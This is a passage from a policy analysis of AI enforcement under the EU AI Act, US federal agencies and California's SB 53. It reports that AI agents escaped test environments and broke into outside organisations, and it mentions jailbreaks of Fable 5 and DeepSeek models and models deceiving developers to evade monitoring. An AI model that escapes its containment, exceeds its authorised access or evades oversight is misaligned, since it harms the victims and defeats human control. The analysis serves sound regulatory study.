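The first power, set out in the European Commission's *Article 91*, is to demand information. The Commission can request the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the provider "shall supply" them. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of its request, and warn the company of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, can also prompt a request if the Panel needs information for its own work.

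If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when documents have not established whether a provider complies, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Britain's AI Security Institute has to negotiate for such access, and lost some of it for 17 days in 2026.

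Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can also "request measures" from a provider, and a provider that ignores the request can be fined. The Commission can tell a provider to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", as any measure must be, though a court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting the most drastic measure.

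The Commission can also settle a case with the provider of a systemic-risk model by making the steps the provider offers to take binding. Christoph points out that EU competition authorities often end cases this way.

The last power is the administrative fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

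Article 101 sets the same ceiling, 3% of turnover, for failing to answer an information request or refusing access for an evaluation as for other breaches. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling for these two failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure comes from Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies, as the table of penalties in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. Since the 2026 amendment, it has also applied to misleading answers to the AI Office about an AI system. OpenAI could therefore be fined up to 3% of its turnover for a false answer about the model behind ChatGPT, but only up to 1% for a false answer about ChatGPT itself.

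Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. But the deterrent effect also depends on the chance of being caught. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. If the Office had a one-in-five chance of detecting and proving a breach, the expected penalty would be at most €120 million, and a few months' lead over a competitor could easily be worth more. AI companies also grow quickly, so a fine based on last year's turnover may be small compared with this year's. Losing access to the European market would hurt a company much more than the fine, so the power to withdraw a model is the stronger threat if companies believe the Commission would use it.

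The Office can enter a company's European premises in a case about a chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to do so in a case about the model itself. This may matter little in practice, because the leading American developers train and test most of their models outside the EU.

### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies.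 It described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

The requests covered copyright and safety. More than 30 companies had to explain how they follow EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had chosen companies that had not published the training-data form or had not replied to informal questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Many developers had given only a sketchy summary of their data or none at all.

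The safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen left out some developers because the Office had already been in close contact with them.

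It is not entirely clear how binding these first letters were. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". In cases about AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. According to Euractiv, the Commission repeats an unanswered request and can fine the company if it ignores the second one.

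The safety questions followed several incidents during the summer. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to be isolated from real systems.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was high time for the providers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

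On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests connected with the attacks. Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin a few days later. The Office had first read the two companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews report. Virkkunen's description of the questions closely matches the safety questions from August, so these may have been the same letters.

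By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to a report summarised in Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

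*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month. By then there was no public report of a fine on any model provider. Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. When it began enforcing the Digital Services Act against large platforms in 2023, it opened several cases within months but imposed no fine in the first year.

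### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The two companies may have a defence, because the Act may not cover models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews raised this question in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and lawyers disagree on the answer, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Article 2 makes a fine difficult, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. If the models that escaped were unreleased, a company can argue that the Act does not cover the incident. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase most naturally means a planned trial outside the laboratory. It is therefore a weak basis for a fine over an accident, even though an agent that breaks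 into another company's servers is acting in the real world.

The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on the company's practices rather than the single test. OpenAI and Anthropic both have advanced models on the European market and a continuing duty to manage the risks of those models. If one team's security failed during a test, the Office can reasonably ask whether the same weaknesses affect the products on sale. The November questions about changes to risk assessment and security fit this approach. The Act also applies in part before release, because a provider must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models.

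A lot depends on which models were involved and whether Europeans could already use them. In September the Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, Cornelißen reports. If a court accepts the narrow reading, the EU will have much the same gap as Britain for models not yet released. That would be a serious weakness, because developers often discover dangerous abilities during testing.

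### Research and testing contracts

The Commission funds AI safety research in several ways, and the funding most closely tied to enforcement pays for tests. In 2025 the AI Office invited bids for six contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five each covered one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The contractors were to model how the harm could happen and develop ways to measure it. The sixth contract was for software to run such tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

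Britain's Alignment Project lets researchers propose their own ideas, whereas the EU contracts follow the categories of risk that providers must assess under the Act. The Office could use the contracts' results directly in an evaluation under Article 92. They are worth less than a third as much as the Alignment Project's first round. Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, funds more basic work and has supported ELSA, a network of universities and companies working on secure and safe AI. This research is less closely tied to enforcement, because academics publish their results for everyone and the Office can use whatever proves relevant.

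The Commission also has its own scientists. Its Joint Research Centre has been studying what should count as a general-purpose model, and the Commission planned to use the results when it clarified the term. This research directly affects enforcement because it helps determine which companies have duties. In July 2026 the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser.

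The research can support enforcement, but there is little public sign so far that it has. The Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model under Article 92 by early December 2026. Until it conducts one, the tests it has paid for can inform its questions but will not provide evidence against a particular company.

The Senate committee that split up the American Atomic Energy Commission would have approved of the AI Office buying its own safety research, but would have been less happy about its role in promoting the technology it regulates. Article 1 of the AI Act commits the EU both to protecting people and to promoting the use of AI, and Abate's job covers "innovation and adoption" as well as testing. The conflict is milder than it was in nuclear power, because most of the companies that the Office might penalise are American and the EU has no special wish to see them grow. It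 would be harder to avoid in a case against Mistral, the leading French developer.

### Dialogue or escalation

For a year before it could punish anyone, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's risk management with the provider and suggest improvements. The European Commission describes these on its service desk as "a first tool of choice", and says the Office will use its formal powers where the dialogues "are not sufficient". The Commission expected to intensify the dialogues after August 2026.

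Civil society groups worry that the Office's talks with companies will continue indefinitely. Before its enforcement powers took effect, researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's leaders asking them to use penalties where appropriate, arguing that the system's credibility depended on it. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By her estimate, that period ends in early February 2027. She wanted the Office, which had only about 35 people working on enforcement, to concentrate on the few companies developing the most capable models.

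A second letter, which Uuk summarised in November, went further. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They argue that the EU should be able to check such claims independently, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in its tests.

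It is too early to call the Office timid. Responsive regulation also begins with dialogue, and the Office has taken further steps when dialogue failed. It sent formal requests to companies that had ignored its informal questions about copyright, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further when their voluntary disclosures were inadequate.

But so far the regulator has only asked questions, which leaves the company in control of most of what the regulator learns. The campaigners have the stronger case on this point. A provider that has just lost control of a model has a strong incentive to describe its new safeguards favourably, and a third round of questions would not change that.

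The Commission also has a political reason for caution. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. Unlike an independent agency, the Commission cannot treat trade as outside its remit, since it would have to deal with the retaliation itself. It may therefore hesitate to impose a justified fine, and companies can anticipate that.

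An evaluation under Article 92 looks like the best next step. It would give the Office evidence that does not come from the company, and the Commission needs an evaluation anyway before it can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It would also be less provocative than a fine. However, testing a model would not explain how it got out of its test environment. For that, the Office needs logs and internal records, which it can demand under Article 91 but cannot go and collect itself.

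The Commission might find it easiest to justify a fine for false or incomplete information. If the records showed that OpenAI or Anthropic had given such information, the Commission could fine the company up to the full 3% for that alone, probably without first having to prove that the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

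## The US federal government: a testing centre, a consumer regulator and export controls

The United States has no general AI law and no equivalent of the European AI Office, so federal officials mostly use powers that Congress created for other purposes. A centre in the Commerce Department tests advanced models if their developers agree. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue companies that deceive or injure consumers. Another part of the Commerce Department controls exports, and in June 2026 it used that power to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models.

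### The testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Like the British institute, CAISSI cannot penalise a company or stop a release.

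Companies give the centre access to their models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and AI Law Wiki (2026) lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The 2024 agreements covered major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for publishing the results.

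The centre did publish some of its work. In September 2025 it reported on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test without permission. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison.

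NIST also writes guidance. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for finding and reducing an AI system's risks. In early 2026 the centre began work on standards for AI agents. State law has given some of this advice legal weight. In Texas, a company can defend itself against the attorney general partly by showing that it followed NIST's supplement on generative AI.

The centre lost two directors in 2026. The first started in April and left within days, and the second resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News.

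Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises a report by The Information, says that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

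Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that a small unit with $10 million a year could become more prominent, and perhaps get more money, by working closer to the president. A White House official told The Information that the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

Both readings could be right. Test results probably have more influence when the testers work beside the people who decide what to do about them. But those people also have the job of keeping American AI ahead, and because the arrangement is informal, there is no public rule on who may change a finding. With the reports missing, outsiders can no longer compare what the centre found with what the White House did, so a loss of independence is harder to rule out. The reports stopped before the planned move, though after Lutnick's invitation,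 so their absence doesn't prove interference. The centre's allocation in November was still $10 million.

A House bill would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, and expected to settle the funding before the full House took up the bill.

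After the committee vote, the bill still had to pass both chambers. A statute would make the centre harder to close or rename, but it would protect the centre's findings only if Congress also wrote rules on publishing them.

### Federal research money

Most federal money for AI safety research comes from science and defence agencies that have no authority over AI companies. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, opened a programme on the safety of machine-learning systems, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. It announced $10.9 million in grants that October. That year the NSF and NIST also backed a $20 million institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland.

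The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has paid for work on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. It also ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws, which ended in 2025 with a $4 million first prize.

The government also gives academics access to computers, data and software that their universities could not afford, through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme since 2024. Obernolte worries that advanced research will otherwise happen only privately at large companies. The House science committee voted 29–0 to make the resource permanent. It also approved bills under which NIST would set up a voluntary programme to track AI flaws and the NSF would train people to build trustworthy systems.

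The NSF chooses projects through reviews by other scientists, which protects the projects from influence by both the companies and the enforcers. The drawback is that the FTC and the export-control office don't set the research questions, whereas the European AI Office does so through its testing contracts. In June 2026 the president told the White House budget office to look for existing grant money that could go towards AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, but the order added no new money.

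### What the Federal Trade Commission can reach

The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that applies to almost every kind of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

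Both tests apply to AI because neither is limited to particular technologies. The commission could easily show deception if a company advertised a chatbot as safe for children after finding in its own tests that it was unsafe. Releasing an AI agent with poor security might be unfair, but the commission would have to show the injury and weigh it against the product's benefits. It has therefore had more success with false advertising than with dangerous design. In 2025 it finalised a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". That December it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

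The commission's main weakness is that it often cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It can seek civil penalties only when a company breaks an existing FTC order, a specific rule or certain statutes, such as the one on children's privacy, or when the company already knew that the commission had found the same conduct unlawful in an earlier case. Until 2021 the FTC could often go straight to a federal court to make such a company repay its customers, but the Supreme Court ruled that year that the law did not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds for dishonest or fraudulent conduct, but the process is slower.

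Two settlements from October 2026, neither about AI, illustrate the difference. According to the law-firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 13, 2026), a group of car dealers accused of leaving mandatory fees out of its advertised prices agreed to an injunction. A martial arts franchisor and its sales partner, accused of breaking both the FTC's rule on franchises and the general ban, agreed to an injunction and $1.85 million.

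Companies can also pay to settle cases. Cox Media Group, a broadcasting and advertising company, had marketed a service called Active Listening, which it said used AI to target advertisements based on what people said near their phones. The FTC finalised a $930,000 settlement with the company in August 2026. That amount is typical of the agency's AI cases and would be negligible for a leading AI developer.

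A settlement of this kind normally comes with an order, and breaking the order carries civil penalties, so the first case works mainly as a warning. In the deterrence condition, F is close to zero for a first offence, apart from legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation, so a firm may still gain from the offence even if it is certain to be caught. That is tolerable for misleading advertisements, which a company can correct, but much less suitable for AI safety, where the first offence may be the one that causes the harm.

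The FTC also issues guidance, and its most contested recent effort concerns state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump told the commission to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The FTC published a proposed policy statement in July 2026. The statement is only the agency's opinion, and a court would decide whether federal law overrides a state law. But companies could cite it when they challenge state laws, so the FTC might weaken rules that other regulators enforce.

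The FTC has recently turned its attention to the largest developers. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a form of information request, to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The FTC asked about security failures, privacy and safeguards, and requested marketing materials and internal documents on how the companies describe their products' risks. It plans to make senior executives testify.

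The request for marketing materials suggests a deception case, in which the FTC would compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. This looks easier to prove than unfairness, which would require the FTC to show injury to consumers, because the known victims of the break-ins were mostly other organisations. The demands do not mean that either company broke the law. If a company refused to answer, the FTC would have to ask a judge to enforce the demand, whereas the European Commission can fine a model provider directly.

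### How the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, which it intended for government bodies and selected companies because it could find software vulnerabilities. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

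Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. To act quickly, the Commerce Department can send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes the licence requirement at once and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, and it had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

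Lutnick relied on a law about emerging technologies essential to national security and on a regulation against diverting exports to foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises doubts about how far either applies. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

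Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes a view more favourable to the government. Export rules define technology broadly enough that they arguably cover some of what a model writes, such as instructions for a cyber-attack. On this view, the department could control dangerous outputs but could justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to jailbreak Fable 5, and that this amounted to making a cyber-weapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and it refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. More than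 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the controls, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the testing centre at NIST. He also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, did not have to approve the letter.

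The controls lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He noted that the company had promised to work with the government on standards for releasing the models (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new assessment of the risk that the models could reach foreign militaries or spies (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and both were available again on 1 July.

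The letter was an effective sanction. It stopped a product within hours and won concessions within two weeks, while the European Commission was still asking questions months after its first requests. But the government moved this quickly by skipping the steps that would have tested its case, such as a hearing, a published reason or a second department's opinion.

Kessler's answer also matters for the argument about candour. The centre cannot impose penalties itself, but it belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau, and both answer to Lutnick. If the centre's tests supplied the grounds for the letter, a company that shows it a worrying result takes about the same risk as it would by showing one to an enforcer. There is no public evidence that companies have shown the centre less since then. The threat may have made them more willing to take part, but it gives them no reason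 to volunteer bad news.

### The unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that promised a voluntary approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, use classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

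Officials finished the framework around the 1 August deadline, went through it with selected companies on 4 August and said they would not publish it. People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that it covered only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). During the review, a model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were.

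Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, sued for the text. Allen (2026) sets out its request in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that another law protects and privileged internal documents. The exemption for privileged documents is hard to reconcile with a finished text whose contents officials had already discussed with private companies.

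The cyber tests are kept secret for good reasons, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons do not justify keeping the deadlines, the definitions and the rules for choosing partners secret too. Companies cannot follow the guidance if they have not seen it, and Congress cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly. In September, after AI agents had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a further voluntary pact. By November his administration had not said how it would check on them.

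### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the case at length in August in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Some on the free-market right agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

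Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's permission before it sells something, and faces consequences if it sells without permission. Formally, the United States has no such rule for AI models. The executive order disclaims one, and Just Security argues that a president could not create one without authority from Congress. The framework leaves out open models and, apparently, many smaller companies. The letter to Anthropic came three days after the launch, so it was closer to a product recall than to a refused licence. It restricted only foreign access, so a company that could reliably identify its American users might have kept serving them.

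OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for Conner's view. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned open access but changed course "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld new models from British testers at the White House's request.

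Asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The 30-day review is therefore voluntary only in a limited sense, because a company that declines to cooperate risks restrictions on the distribution of its models.

So Conner is right that the government has this power, at least over the few companies that make the most advanced closed models. None of them could safely release one against the government's wishes. But the word "licensing" makes the procedure sound fairer than it is. Licence applicants normally know the test, get a decision by a set date and can appeal, and a licence protects its holder once granted. Fable 5 had already gone through pre-release reviews by the American and British governments, according to the think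 tank CEPA, and the Commerce Department still forced it off the market. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5, he reserved the right to change the conditions and the list of approved users at any time.

Unclear rules also weaken deterrence. A company can compare the gain from a breach with the expected penalty only if it knows what counts as a breach. The possible penalty here is enormous, but a developer cannot tell which capability or faulty safeguard would trigger it. The sensible response is to stay on good terms with officials, which may do little to make a model safer. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "almost vibes-based" in comments to Politico quoted by PYMNTS.

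Conner also warns that a president could use such a system to favour friends and punish enemies. His examples are hypothetical, but Anthropic had reason to worry. It was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. At the time, the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. But it also restrained OpenAI's next release two weeks later, and it quickly dropped the controls on Anthropic. Haste and inexperience explain the administration's actions at least as well as revenge does.

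Conner and Rozenshtein both want Congress to replace the improvised system with a statute. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar. He wanted a power to block dangerous models, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the June directive set aside. A ruling against the department would remove most of the threat behind the framework, and Congress would then have to decide whether it wanted a licensing system.

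### The Schatz and Warner bill

Federal officials can now advise a developer, ask it for access or seek an FTC order that may carry no fine. If these very mild measures fail, they have only a very severe one left, which is to try to cut off the model. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid depends on the steps in between, because companies know that a regulator whose only serious sanction is drastic will hesitate to use it for an ordinary breach.

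A bill from the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a federal AI safety board backed by daily penalties. Warner was also among the senators who wrote to the administration on 3 August about the Anthropic shutdown and the framework, according to the law firm Spencer Fane.

Daily penalties answer part of Stigler's objection to flat fines, since the company always has a reason to stop sooner. If the rate were $1 million a day, a developer that left a known security fault open for a month would owe about $30 million, and it would save $1 million for each day sooner it fixed the fault. The same rate would do little about an agent that breaks into a hospital's network in one afternoon. The law would need a separate penalty that reflected the harm, or a power to stop the agent's release.

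The board would also need its own way of finding out what models can do. The testing centre would be the obvious source, since it already has staff and agreements with five developers. But those agreements are voluntary, and companies might be slower to sign new ones if their test results went straight to a body that could fine them daily. Congress faced a similar choice in 1974 and gave the nuclear regulator its own research office and legal powers to inspect nuclear plants.

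## California: one law that divides the jobs, and a lawsuit against OpenAI

California legislated on frontier AI before Congress did. On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law makes different state bodies responsible for research computing, incident reports, advice on updating the law, and penalties. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and the office that collects incident reports concluded that the law had not required a report. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, still sued OpenAI, under laws that long predate AI.

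### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a "kill switch" and annual outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety practices, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote a new bill that dropped both requirements and relied on disclosure instead.

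The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it looks for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures unreleased models and how it uses outside assessors. The developer decides what the framework contains but must then follow it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how outside assessors were involved. As with the EU's code, no public body has to approve the framework.

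The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

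The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from such use. Britain does not require developers to send such summaries.

Employees who work on safety incidents can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

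### Who does what under SB 53

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
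- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The reporting portal is open to developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make companies willing to write more frankly. But the office may pass them to other state agencies, so the enforcer could still see them. From 2027, the office must give legislators an anonymised summary each year.

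By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can change them.

The attorney general enforces the law and can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a document or report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty if they don't.

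An analysis by a California State Assembly committee shows that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day, so the fine alone is unlikely to stop it from skipping a safety assessment if that gets a product to market a week earlier. The law depends more on embarrassment, since anyone can see that a company has not published a report.

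None of these bodies is responsible for writing detailed guidance on what a good framework contains. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) try to supply some in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They call SB 53 a "trust but verify" law because it lets companies design their own precautions while public bodies check the companies' claims, and they think its main value is the evidence it produces for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

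SB 53 seems to provide only weak checks on companies. It does not let the state test a model or inspect a company, and it requires no audit. Ziosi and colleagues say California needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

### Whether CalCompute has money

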